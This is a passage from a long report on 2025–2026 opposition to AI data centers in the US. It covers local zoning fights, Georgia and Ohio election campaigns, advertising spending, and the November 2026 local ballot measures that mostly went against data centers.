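The opponents included a local residents' coalition, the county branch of the NAACP, the Sierra Club and the Southern Environmental Law Center. Three days before the county board voted in April 2025, the law center released a Harvard study estimating that the plant's pollution would cause $625 million in cumulative healthcare costs. Residents repeatedly cited the study in their testimony.

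Balico asked to withdraw its application, but the board refused 5–2 and then denied the rezoning 6–1. Balico therefore could not avoid a denial by withdrawing, as Google later did in Indianapolis. The case also shows a problem with the NRSC's advice that data centers should bring their own power, because the power plant Balico planned for its data centers became the main reason to reject the project.

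### Projects that went ahead

Local resistance can also fail or succeed too late. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion AI data center on 1,900 acres with OpenAI and Oracle. In April 2026, the city became the first US municipality to pass a referendum requiring voters' approval for data center tax incentives above $10 million, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The rule applies only to future incentives, so it did not stop the Vantage project, which had made the subject controversial.

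The threshold is low for the industry. The tax abatement for the former Nationwide building in New Albany, Ohio, is worth about $29 million over 15 years, so even that modest data center would have needed a vote. The referendum also differs from the NRSC's proposal because residents vote on the tax deal rather than on whether a company can build.

Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it. In Utah, Box Elder County approved the Stratos project, a 9-gigawatt campus on 40,000 acres, despite local opposition. Residents then began collecting signatures to force a referendum.

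### Secrecy and distrust

Secrecy is a leading complaint in all seven disputes that Gutierrez studied in detail, including those in Peculiar, Indianapolis, Warrenton and Pittsylvania County. A company such as Google has reasons to keep its plans quiet, since landowners could ask for more money for their farms and competitors could learn where it intends to expand. But residents who discover a project late have little time to ask questions, and they may suspect that officials have already made up their minds.

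Officials who refuse to sign a secrecy agreement can face the same suspicion. In Monroe County, Georgia, opponents of a $6 billion data center talked about a nondisclosure agreement that was actually for a different project, by Google. The county had publicly refused to sign one. Several hundred people still came to the August 2025 meeting, which had to move to a larger building, and the commissioners rejected the rezoning 5–0.

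It is unclear whether secrecy matters more to opponents than water or electricity. Gutierrez calls secrecy the dominant argument, but also reports that water was the most cited concern in the public record. In Heatmap's review of disputes in 2025, water came up in more than 40% of cases. Opponents in Gallup's national survey mostly mentioned resources, though few of them would have had a local secrecy agreement to object to. Secrecy may do more to organize people who already dislike a project than to make people dislike it.

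Residents in Peculiar and Indianapolis were right that somebody had concealed from them who would use the proposed data centers, which bears on the NRSC's claim that the companies had a perception problem. The companies could fix that problem, as the committee hoped, but only by disclosing their plans before officials negotiate the main terms, not by advertising jobs.

Better terms may not win back people who already distrust a developer. Opponents of a proposed $1.5 billion data center in San Marcos, Texas, said it threatened the aquifer and spring-fed river that the city depends on. The planning commission rejected the project in March 2025, and in August it failed to get the supermajority it needed on the city council. The developer returned with stronger promises to limit its water use, but the council rejected an agreement for the site 5–2 in February 2026, after more than 130 public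 comments. The council then changed the city's development code to restrict the use of drinking water for cooling.

Opposition regularly crosses party lines. Data Center Watch's first report reviewed statements by elected officials in districts where companies wanted to build large data centers. Of the officials who publicly opposed a project, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Most of the projects were in Republican-leaning states, so the figures don't show that Republicans were more hostile. Republicans tended to criticize tax breaks, while Democrats tended to criticize the environmental effects, but both complained about the demand for power. These differences seldom hinder local alliances, because members only need to agree that the project should stop.

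### Protests

On July 18, 2026, protesters in Imperial, California, joined a nationwide protest against the expansion of AI data centers, according to Brookings. *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Perrotta, August 2026) included a photograph of a woman at a Texas rally holding a sign that read "Don't Ruin Texas". On October 5, people demonstrated outside New York's City Hall before a council committee hearing.

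The demonstrations show that some opponents cared enough to turn out, which can't be learned from an opinion poll. But Perrotta's headline greatly exaggerates their success, since Data Center Watch's largest quarterly total is 75 projects, including delayed ones.

### The projects without a dispute

Data center projects that councils approve without opposition seldom make the news, and none of the three trackers would count them. According to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, nearly 100 projects met some form of opposition in 2025. By August 2026, more than 3,000 projects were proposed or in progress. The two figures cover different periods, but most projects had probably not faced a recorded dispute.

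Contested projects may have become more likely to fail. According to Heatmap, developers canceled about a quarter of the projects that faced opposition in 2025 and about half of those that faced it in 2026. The true share could be lower in both years, because disputes that lead to cancellations are easier to find.

The case histories have the same problem, because Relae's list includes only projects that stopped or stalled. Even if secrecy is common in those cases, it may be just as common among data centers that won approval. A researcher would have to compare refused and approved projects of similar size in similar places to find out whether secrecy made refusal more likely.

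It also complicates Gutierrez's conclusion that the communities most exposed to pollution are the least likely to stop a data center. Gutierrez compared the areas within three miles of the 46 sites with the rest of the country. Only two were in the top fifth nationally for their share of low-income residents, and four for their share of people of color. If the sites were typical of the country, about nine would be in the top fifth on each measure, or somewhat fewer because the comparison uses the typical neighborhood around each site.

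The typical household income around the projects that opponents stopped was about $82,000, compared with $77,000 nationally. Most of the large data centers that opened in 2026 were in ZIP codes with below-average incomes, according to Realtor.com, which suggests that the difference isn't due to companies proposing fewer projects in poorer areas. These figures support Gutierrez's conclusion that poorer communities have more trouble winning, although they don't show whether those communities resisted and lost, never organized or wanted the investment.

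### Why Buckeye supported a second project

Buckeye offers a rare comparison between a rejected project and a more welcome one by the same developer, Tract. The first site was on county land next to the city. Planners in Buckeye and Goodyear objected that the buildings would be too tall, spoil views and fit neither city's development plan. For the second project, Tract talked to the authorities first and won the mayor's support. It also chose a site near the airport, where tall industrial buildings probably bothered fewer people.

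In April 2026, two months after the San Marcos city council's final vote against a $1.5 billion data center project, county officials there let the developer Cloudburst go ahead with one worth more than $10 billion. Texas counties have much less control over land use than cities do, so the county may have had few grounds to refuse.

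## How data centers entered the 2026 campaigns

Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed council members over a single data center. A November 2025 election in Georgia, which was mainly about electricity bills, was an early sign that the issue could also help candidates for statewide office.

### Georgia's utility regulator

The five elected members of the Georgia Public Service Commission regulate the rates and profits of Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility. All five were Republicans when Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson defeated two of them in 2025. Each won nearly 63% of the vote, according to *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* (Amy, 2025). Apart from US Senate seats, Democrats had not won a statewide office in Georgia since 2006.

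The two Democrats campaigned on both data centers' demand for power and frustration over rate increases, according to Capitol Beat, a news service that covers Georgia's government. Amy credits power bills for their win and doesn't mention data centers. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the commission had approved six increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill. Amy attributes the increases to natural gas costs and construction, including that of two nuclear reactors. Tim Echols, one of the defeated Republicans, said the Democrats "did a good job focusing everything on that power bill".

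Republicans called the result a fluke. Turnout was only 30% of that in the previous year's presidential election, and city elections had drawn Democrats in Atlanta to the polls. But Atlanta's turnout cannot explain why the two Democrats also carried Columbia County, a suburban county near Augusta that Trump had won by 62% to 37%.

In late 2025, days before Hubbard and Johnson took office, the commission approved nearly 10,000 MW of new power resources for Georgia Power. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) says that about 80% will serve new large customers such as data centers and that the agreement protects existing customers from the cost. The commission's staff had at first recommended approving only about 3,000 MW outright and making the rest depend on firm commitments from data centers, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request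 Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*. The approval tied the commission's decisions much more closely to data centers before two of its seats came up for election in 2026.

Hubbard's first term lasted only a year, so he ran again in November 2026 and won. Shelia Edwards, another Democrat, took a seat that a Republican had given up to run for Congress. Their victories gave Democrats three of the five seats and their first majority in at least 20 years. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races, Swartz reports. Pro-industry groups backed Edwards's opponent, Josh Tolbert, with more than $3 million, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats.

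Georgia Power had tried to calm voters by freezing its basic rates and then lowering bills over the summer. In August it announced that it would supply 3,200 MW to an OpenAI data center in Savannah, and said the deal would cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month. The public could not check that figure because Georgia Power released the contract without the energy prices or construction costs, according to *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026).

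The 2026 result is weaker evidence about data centers than the 2025 one because Democrats won all ten statewide races in Georgia that night, according to Sanders. Hubbard and Edwards might have won on party loyalty alone. Krugman (2026), in *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*, found that Democrats also won some utility regulator races in Republican states, after millions of dollars in outside spending.

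The commission can influence who pays for a data center's electricity, but it cannot approve or block the data center itself. Hubbard plans hearings on why electricity bills are so high.

### Two records in Ohio

Jon Husted was Ohio's lieutenant governor from 2019 until January 2025. One month into the job, he welcomed Google's plan for a $600 million data center in New Albany and said Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". He promoted a $7.8 billion Amazon investment in 2023 and another $2.3 billion from Google in 2024, according to Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him* reports that he also led ribbon-cutting ceremonies.

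Sherrod Brown's record was shorter but also favorable to the industry. As a senator in 2010, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In a 2015 press release, he welcomed Amazon's cloud business to New Albany. Sivaraman found no other public statement about data centers from Brown's years in Congress.

Brown had more money for advertising than Husted. At the end of March 2026, his campaign had $16.5 million in the bank and Husted's had just under $9 million, according to federal filings cited in the Washington Examiner's *Jon Husted keeps cool despite Sherrod Brown’s fundraising and polling gaining steam* (2026).

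In early June, Brown was still cautious about data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he said investors should pay for their electricity and that he was unaware of a drive to put a data center ban on Ohio's ballot. Later that month, he told Spectrum News that Ohio should end its tax breaks for data centers.

### The face of data centers

Brown's first television ad about data centers began running in early July (Cama, 2026, *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race*). The ad called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of cutting "sweetheart tax deals" while residents' electricity bills exploded. Signal Ohio pointed out that the ad didn't say what Brown would do differently. Brown had released two more ads by July 20 (Parks, 2026, *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*). In one of his July ads, he promised to make data centers pay the full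 cost of their electricity.

The advertisements were right that Husted had championed data centers, but they exaggerated his responsibility. Three claims from the campaign can be compared with public figures:

- Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's study gives the same total for incentives from 2017 to 2024, a period that began two years before Husted became lieutenant governor. Ohio had created its sales tax exemption in 2011.
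- They also accused him of causing electric bills "to spike by thousands of dollars". The average Ohio bill rose by 53% in the five years to June 2026, Sivaraman reports, so a household that now pays $150 a month pays about $620 a year more than it did in 2021. That could add up to thousands of dollars over several years, but it includes every cause of higher bills. At the roughly $11 a month that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers' effect on capacity prices, an extra $2,000 would take about 15 years.
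- Brown called Husted the "point man" for 230 or 240 new data centers. That is about the number in the whole state, including some that opened before 2019.

Attacking data centers was also risky for Brown because construction unions value the work. Dorsey Hager, who leads the Columbus-area building trades council, estimated that data centers provided at least 40% of its members' working hours. Sivaraman reports that the Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council had endorsed Brown in March. Signal Ohio, however, found that the Cleveland council had endorsed Husted and that the state trades' political organization was neutral. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, thought Brown had weighed the unions' support against the votes available and was "trying to win this election".

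### How both men shifted

Husted answered with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he introduced the day after one of Brown's July advertisements came out. The Times Leader reported that the bill would require state utility regulators to consider making the largest electricity users cover the costs of the power plants and lines they need, but would leave the decision to the states. A House committee unanimously approved a companion bill. Energy experts told Sivaraman that federal legislation would do little to lower bills, because state commissions and regional grid operators hold most of the power.

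Husted changed his tone more slowly. On July 22 he defended data centers on a conservative podcast, arguing that everyone who goes online uses them, so "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem". But he said in an interview later that month that the companies had "earned that backlash" and that Ohio should stop granting its sales tax break to new projects, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026).

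Husted gave an explanation similar to the one in the NRSC's August memo, saying the companies had done "a terrible job" of explaining the value of data centers. He also faulted them for not offering to pay local communities' energy bills.

He denied changing his position, telling Spectrum News "It's not really a shift" because he had always tried to make the companies pay local property taxes. But local governments decide those taxes in Ohio, and several had waived the whole tax on Amazon and Google buildings for at least 15 years.

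By August, Brown and Husted agreed on most of the policy. Both wanted data centers to pay for their own electricity, the state to stop offering its tax break to new projects, and local communities to decide whether to accept them. Neither supported a moratorium, although 71% of Ohioans did in a Bowling Green State University poll that Sivaraman cites. The remaining dispute was over who had brought the data centers to Ohio. Republicans pointed to Brown's 2015 press release, but Husted ran no advertisements about data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

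The candidates for governor went further, though data centers drew less attention in their race. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed a moratorium that would apply if companies failed to meet requirements on costs, union labor, transparency and the environment. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, had repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics*. He now wanted to halt new projects until legislators required data centers to give nearby residents free electricity.

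### How much campaigns spent

AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, and NPR, which analyzed AdImpact's data, published very different totals for the period up to August.

| | AdImpact | NPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Broadcast advertisements about data centers | Advertisements mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate |
| Total | $7.6 million | Over $45 million |
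| Democrats | About $5.5 million | Over $21 million |
| Republicans | About $2 million | Over $22 million |

*Spending on advertisements about data centers, up to August 2026*

The gap arises partly because AdImpact assigns each ad no more than three issues, according to its *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026). An ad that mentions data centers in passing may therefore appear only in NPR's total. In AdImpact's narrower count, Brown spent the most, at $2.4 million, and Husted was the main target. Advertisers spent about $2 million attacking him, or 72% of all spending on negative ads about data centers.

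Georgia's race for governor contributed heavily to the near tie NPR found between the parties. It accounted for $12.8 million in spending, more than any other race. Six of the nine advertisements there attacked the Republican lieutenant governor, Burt Jones, who lost his party's runoff in June. MPR News, which carried NPR's analysis, reports that these six used data centers as part of a broader accusation of corruption. Some of the Republican spending therefore came from Republicans attacking each other.

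Senate races accounted for about $5.3 million of NPR's total, compared with $32 million for governors' races. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was because the federal government plays little part in approving data centers. Brown was unusual among Senate candidates in making data centers a dominant theme.

Nationally, data centers were still a minor subject in August. They made up 0.25% of the ad spending that AdImpact had classified by issue and ranked 43rd of 78 issues. But the number of ads was growing fast, with 42 new ones from January to June and 55 in July and August, according to AdImpact. By October 31, spending on these ads had reached $173 million, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). That is almost four times NPR's August figure, though the two may not cover the same races.

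Advertising records are better evidence than candidates' interviews of what campaigns expected to work, because airtime costs money. They cannot show whether the advertisements changed any votes. The growth in advertising also doesn't prove that the early advertisements succeeded, since campaigns spend more on nearly every issue as an election approaches.

### Bans, pauses and conditions

Some candidates who opposed data centers wanted to ban construction with no end date, while others wanted a moratorium, which would only pause it. Others wanted to let companies keep building if they met requirements such as paying for their own power.

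| Politician | Office sought in 2026 | Position | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chuck Gray (R) | US House, Wyoming | Federal ban | Ban |
| Abdul El-Sayed (D) | US Senate, Michigan | State and federal moratoriums | Pause |
| Mike Rogers (R) | US Senate, Michigan | One-year statewide moratorium | Pause |
| Keisha Lance Bottoms (D) | Governor, Georgia | Statewide pause in construction | Pause |
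| Gina Hinojosa (D) | Governor, Texas | Moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions | Pause |
| Greg Abbott (R) | Governor, Texas | No new grid approvals until an audit; companies pay for infrastructure | Pause and conditions |
| Josh Shapiro (D) | Governor, Pennsylvania | Executive order restricting development | Conditions |
| James Talarico (D) | US Senate, Texas | End the state sales tax exemption | Conditions |
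| Tom Barrett (R) | US House, Michigan | Federal bill to preserve local control | Local decision |

*Positions on data centers taken by candidates during the 2026 campaigns*

Gray, a Republican, proposed the only ban in the table. He won his primary on August 18 after running advertisements that promised to "stop data centers", Axios reported. The positions of Bottoms, Hinojosa and Talarico come from an opinion article, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

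The NRSC warned in its memo that politicians across the country would turn away from data centers if Husted lost. Many had already done so by the time Axios published the memo on August 19. Hinojosa, who called Texas the "wild west of data centers", had asked Abbott for a moratorium in July. El-Sayed called for moratoriums in the days before his August primary. He also held a rally in front of the OpenAI and Oracle site in Saline Township, according to *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026).

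Republican responses became more visible after the memo leaked. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reports that Rogers called for his moratorium, Barrett attacked "big tech billionaires" and Abbott publicized an earlier directive that paused progress on projects seeking to connect to the Texas grid. The memo cannot have prompted Abbott's directive, though it may have led him to publicize it.

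Rogers and Barrett also had local reasons to speak up. Rogers's opponent in the Michigan Senate race, El-Sayed, also wanted a pause. Barrett's Democratic challenger, William Lawrence, had spent $345,000 on advertisements about data centers by August. Lawrence had not planned to campaign on data centers but did so because voters kept raising the subject, according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*.

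Opponents attacked two governors, Abbott and Shapiro, for having courted the industry. Abbott had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Shapiro signed his order after Stacy Garrity, his Republican opponent, said he was "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. In Wisconsin, the Republican Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally, called his opponent "data center David Crowley" and said he would not roll back tax breaks. A group supporting Crowley spent $634,795 in August on an ad that promised he would stop data centers from raising energy bills.

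A promise also means less when the candidate cannot carry it out. A governor can pause state approvals, as Abbott did, but a US senator cannot impose a moratorium on a state. Rogers's proposal would have needed action by Michigan's government. Talarico wanted to end a tax exemption that only Texas legislators could repeal, although he also wanted the federal government to step in. El-Sayed, by contrast, called for a federal moratorium, which would be up to Congress.

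### The case for building

President Trump was the most prominent defender of data centers. He argued that communities should welcome them for the jobs, the investment and the country's lead in AI. He acknowledged the objection about power costs in his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but in September he dismissed the opposition as "a hoax". West told NPR that Trump seemed "oblivious to public opinion" and, unlike most politicians, was not adjusting his position to it.

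Other Republicans defended construction with conditions. A party operative told NPR that the most popular answer was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy". The operative added that the country needed data centers to compete with China and that they would bring jobs to local communities.

The industry cited large totals to make its economic case in Ohio. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told Signal Ohio that data centers supported more than 106,000 jobs in the state and contributed $11.4 billion to its economy in 2024. The Ohio chamber's study counted 36,700 permanent and construction jobs at the data centers themselves that year. The coalition's figure presumably also includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages, which are much harder to attribute to data centers.

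Diorio also argued that suspending the sales tax exemption would put Ohio at a disadvantage, because at least 36 other states, including all of Ohio's neighbors, offer one. Matt Szollosi, who leads the state building trades' political organization, also told legislators that if Ohio became less competitive, it would lose projects and his members would lose the chance to work on them. The evidence from Georgia and Brookings suggests that this risk is lower for hyperscale sites than for smaller ones.

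Terry Joyce, the president of the Cleveland Building Trades Council, pointed to Meta's agreement to buy electricity from the Perry nuclear plant in northeastern Ohio. He believed the deal would help keep the plant open and its union members employed. Such a contract usually leaves less power for other customers, but it preserves the region's supply if the plant would otherwise have closed.

### The industry's answer

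Technology companies had started advertising before the NRSC asked them to. By January 2026, Meta had spent more than $6 million on television ads promoting data centers as a source of jobs, according to the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026). One ad showed the diner, farm and high school football field of Altoona, a small town in Iowa. The ads ran in state capitals and Washington, so Meta probably wanted to reach legislators as well as voters.

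The Data Center Coalition runs local advocacy groups in eight states, including Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that their advertisements in five states have nearly 54 million YouTube views. Some of the advertisements claim that, across the nation, "data centers are paying their own energy costs." This is misleading in PJM's region because a data center can pay for its own capacity and still raise the price for everyone else. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Moore that in most cases before regulators, the companies were not covering the cost of new power plants.

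A more openly political network formed around Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Moore reports that its affiliates had spent more than $28 million on congressional races by early September. Leading the Future chose candidates mainly for their views on AI regulation, so its record doesn't directly test whether supporting data centers loses votes. Stan (2026) reports that its biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, lost.

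The network campaigned for data centers through Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot founded in 2025 that doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). On August 31, less than two weeks after the date on the NRSC's memo, the group announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group had about $50 million on hand for advertising, research and recruiting supporters, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It also created a super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates.

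Build American AI spent at least $2.54 million on television advertisements in Ohio, according to *Revealed*, an analysis by Donnelly and Takver (2026) for the climate news site DeSmog. That is slightly more than Brown had spent on broadcast advertisements about data centers by August, and about 5% of the money Build American AI said it had. The industry thus answered the NRSC's call for help, but it spent little in Ohio compared with what it could afford.

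The group's message had also moved toward the opponents' demands. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes an earlier social media post in which the group offered a simpler defense, "Data centers are not evil." The group now praised Abbott for making companies pay for what they consume and said that data centers "must benefit communities first". This was closer to the conditions in Fabrizio's script for Republican candidates than to Meta's advertisements about jobs.

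Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 grassroots supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on online advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each. Signing a form in response to an advertisement takes much less commitment than attending a zoning hearing, so the list is poor evidence of support in the places where companies want to build.

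The memo caused friction over who should pay for the defense. One Republican operative told Axios that party groups, including the NRSC, had spent months raising money from technology companies and should use it to help candidates under attack. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, called the NRSC's advice to the companies "tone deaf".

### The Climate Power memo

Climate Power, the clean energy group that had commissioned surveys on data centers, also sent a strategy memo to the Democratic National Committee, the party's campaign committees for the House, Senate and governorships, and likely 2028 presidential candidates. Its main message, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*, was that Trump and Republicans had given data centers "a blank check" to raise bills, pollute the air and drain the water supply.

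The memo recommended that Democrats unite around three principles:

- Technology companies should pay their own way.
- Data centers should run on clean energy.
- Communities should have a real say and know how much water and energy a project will use.

The first and third conditions are close to what the NRSC and Fabrizio recommended to Republicans, and the White House also says that companies should cover their costs. Only the clean energy condition clearly separates the parties. It was also the condition that produced a large shift in Climate Power's own surveys, though Brown's campaign focused on electricity bills and tax breaks instead.

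Climate Power therefore used Trump to distinguish Democrats from Republicans on the issue. Its memo acknowledged that some Republican candidates were now demanding accountability from data centers, but argued that "Trump owns the party's position". Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to the group, predicted that Republicans in Congress would become an "army for data centers" on Trump's behalf if they kept their majorities.

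That argument suited Brown, whose opponent had spent six years recruiting data centers and had joined Trump at the White House for the companies' pledge. It was harder to use in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, where Republicans were attacking Democrats for being too friendly to the industry. Democrats also disagreed about what to do next. Hochul had stopped new hyperscale projects in New York, while Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, remained enthusiastic about data centers. The memo allowed for both strict rules and a temporary moratorium.

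## Local ballot measures on November 3, 2026

In August the NRSC recommended allowing data centers only where residents approve them in a local vote. On November 3 dozens of communities voted on data centers, and nearly all of these communities voted against them.

A local ballot measure puts a policy question to the voters of a city, township or county. Residents can often force a vote by collecting signatures, either to propose a rule or to challenge one their council has passed. Councils can also refer questions to voters. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's guide, reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, had found 38 data center measures by September, 31 of them from residents' petitions.

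A tracker that Alex Lundry built for the polling firm Redbud Consulting covered 47 November ballot measures in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. Lundry reports that supporters of restricting data centers won 46 of the measures and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall. National polls had found a similar level of opposition.

Voters sided against data centers on 46 of the 47 measures, whether that required a yes or a no vote. They rejected all 13 measures that would have allowed or supported a data center and passed 33 of the 34 that would have restricted data centers.

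Judging by the 13 defeats, the NRSC's condition of a local vote would probably stop a project that is already controversial, even though it sounds like a compromise between building and banning.

### Why the counts differ

News reports gave several totals for these votes, mostly because they covered different periods:

- Ballotpedia counted 41 measures on November 3, also in 10 states. The restricting side won 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).
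- Ballotpedia's total for the year up to November 13 was 47, because voters had decided six measures before November. The restricting side won 46, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).
- Montminy's total of 50 measures in 13 states also includes votes planned for December.

Lundry's count for a single day and Ballotpedia's count for most of a year are both correctly given as "46 of 47", but the match is a coincidence. Ruddock's account of election night gives a figure of 13 states, which matches Ballotpedia's count. That count includes Arkansas, Michigan and New Hampshire, which had no measure on November 3.

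Lower totals came from incomplete returns. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reported close to 40 successful restrictions, citing an early reading of Lundry's tracker.

Lundry still has six more measures than Ballotpedia for November 3. Both counted 21 in Ohio, so the difference is in other states. Lundry found seven moratorium votes in Maine, while Montminy's list for the year names only four Maine towns, so at least three of the extra measures are probably there. They would be easy to miss because Maine's secretary of state does not report the results of local questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and the tracker had to get them from each town.

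The results were unofficial when Lundry and Montminy published them, but Ballotpedia's November 13 figures show the same winners as its first count.

### Larger majorities for concrete questions

Lundry sorted the 47 measures by type and averaged the restricting side's share of the vote.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
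| Advisory question about allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold, mostly 25 MW | 14 | 71% |
| Rule of procedure that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

*Local measures on November 3, 2026, by type*

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but split more evenly on procedural rules. The gap between the results on procedural rules and those on all other measures supports this. The other differences are small and come from different towns, so they may reflect who was voting rather than what was on the ballot. In addition, a single electorate, in Wilmington, Ohio, decided four of the six measures on specific projects.

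Advisory questions may have drawn large majorities because they have no legal force, so voters could express a view without worrying about the consequences. Outright bans did better than the less strict bans with a threshold, perhaps because the towns most hostile to data centers chose the strictest measures. Sources differ on which bans are outright. Bonatesta counts three in Ohio, while Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five.

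Lundry also thinks it mattered whether the words "data center" appeared on the ballot. The restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used those words and 64% in the nine that didn't. But those nine include the five procedural rules, which averaged 51%, so the other four must have averaged about 80%. Those four are probably Wilmington's rezonings, where voters had heard about the planned data center for months. What voters knew about a measure seems to have mattered more than whether its text named data centers.

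The procedural rules could also divide people who agreed about data centers. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents had to adopt zoning to get any say over a data center planned at an old power plant, but zoning also limits what people can do with their own land. It passed with 53% of 627 ballots. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% of voters approved a measure requiring a public vote on large developments.

The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people. About 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved any large industrial project. Harwood's voters may well have been friendlier to development than most, since the other four procedural rules won 57% of the vote on average and Harwood's won only about 25%. But the VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), a report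 by the Ohio Capital Journal, goes too far in describing Harwood as the only place that welcomed data centers. A voter could dislike extra reviews for every industrial project without wanting a data center.

### Which places voted

Most of these votes took place where opponents were already organized, because residents seldom petition against a project they like. The 73% result is therefore weak evidence about towns that host data centers without much complaint.

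Several petitions by data center opponents had failed to produce a vote by April, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. The city council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that residents were challenging, which made a vote unnecessary.

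The number of voters was also small. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms, so 260,000 votes would be about a quarter of 1% of such an electorate, even if each came from a different person. Many of the places are villages where a few dozen voters could change a close result.

But few of the results were close, and larger places voted the same way. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots were for restrictions. In a partial count in Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83% of votes were to lock in a ban. The national election on the same day also brought in people who would not have turned out just to vote on a data center.

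### Wilmington and Ashville

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, in southwestern Ohio, rezoned four parcels totaling about 546 acres from rural residential to light industrial use for a proposed $6 billion data center. A group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development began a petition to overturn the decision.

The group needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor, which implies that about 3,200 people voted. On March 20 it filed 1,529 signatures, nearly half that turnout.

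The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but the four rezonings stayed on the ballot, and about 80% of voters rejected each one. With that project apparently gone, the vote mainly prevented another developer from using the same zoning. Some residents may also have wanted to rebuke the council for approving the zoning.

In Ashville, a village in Pickaway County south of Columbus, officials had made a deal with the data center company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas power plant. Voters rejected the deal, also by about 80%. As in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, including a power plant in the plan did not persuade residents to support it.

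Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people in northwestern Ohio, faced a similar proposal. Smartland Energy wanted to build a 150 MW gas plant on 46 acres and sell the power to a data center on 100 acres next door. The company had not named the data center's operator. Nearly 77% of voters approved a ban on data centers in the city.

Angela Huffman, a local farmer who leads the advocacy group Farm Action, helped collect signatures for the ban. She told the Ohio Capital Journal that people "already knew about the issue" and that the hard part was reaching them in time. Huffman objected to tax abatements and the lack of local input, but she doesn't oppose AI or development in general. She thought a "level playing field" from the start would have reduced opposition.

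The day after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a "good actor pledge". Its members, including QTS and Vantage, promised to operate openly, invest in their communities and avoid draining local power and water systems. The promise of openness addresses part of Huffman's complaint, but the pledge as reported includes nothing about tax abatements.

In Piqua, north of Dayton, voters banned data centers by two to one. They also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data center a year earlier. In nearby Urbana, voters approved a ban after residents had pressed the city for a moratorium (Martinez-Smiley, 2026, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*).

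### Conserve Ohio and the 25-megawatt threshold

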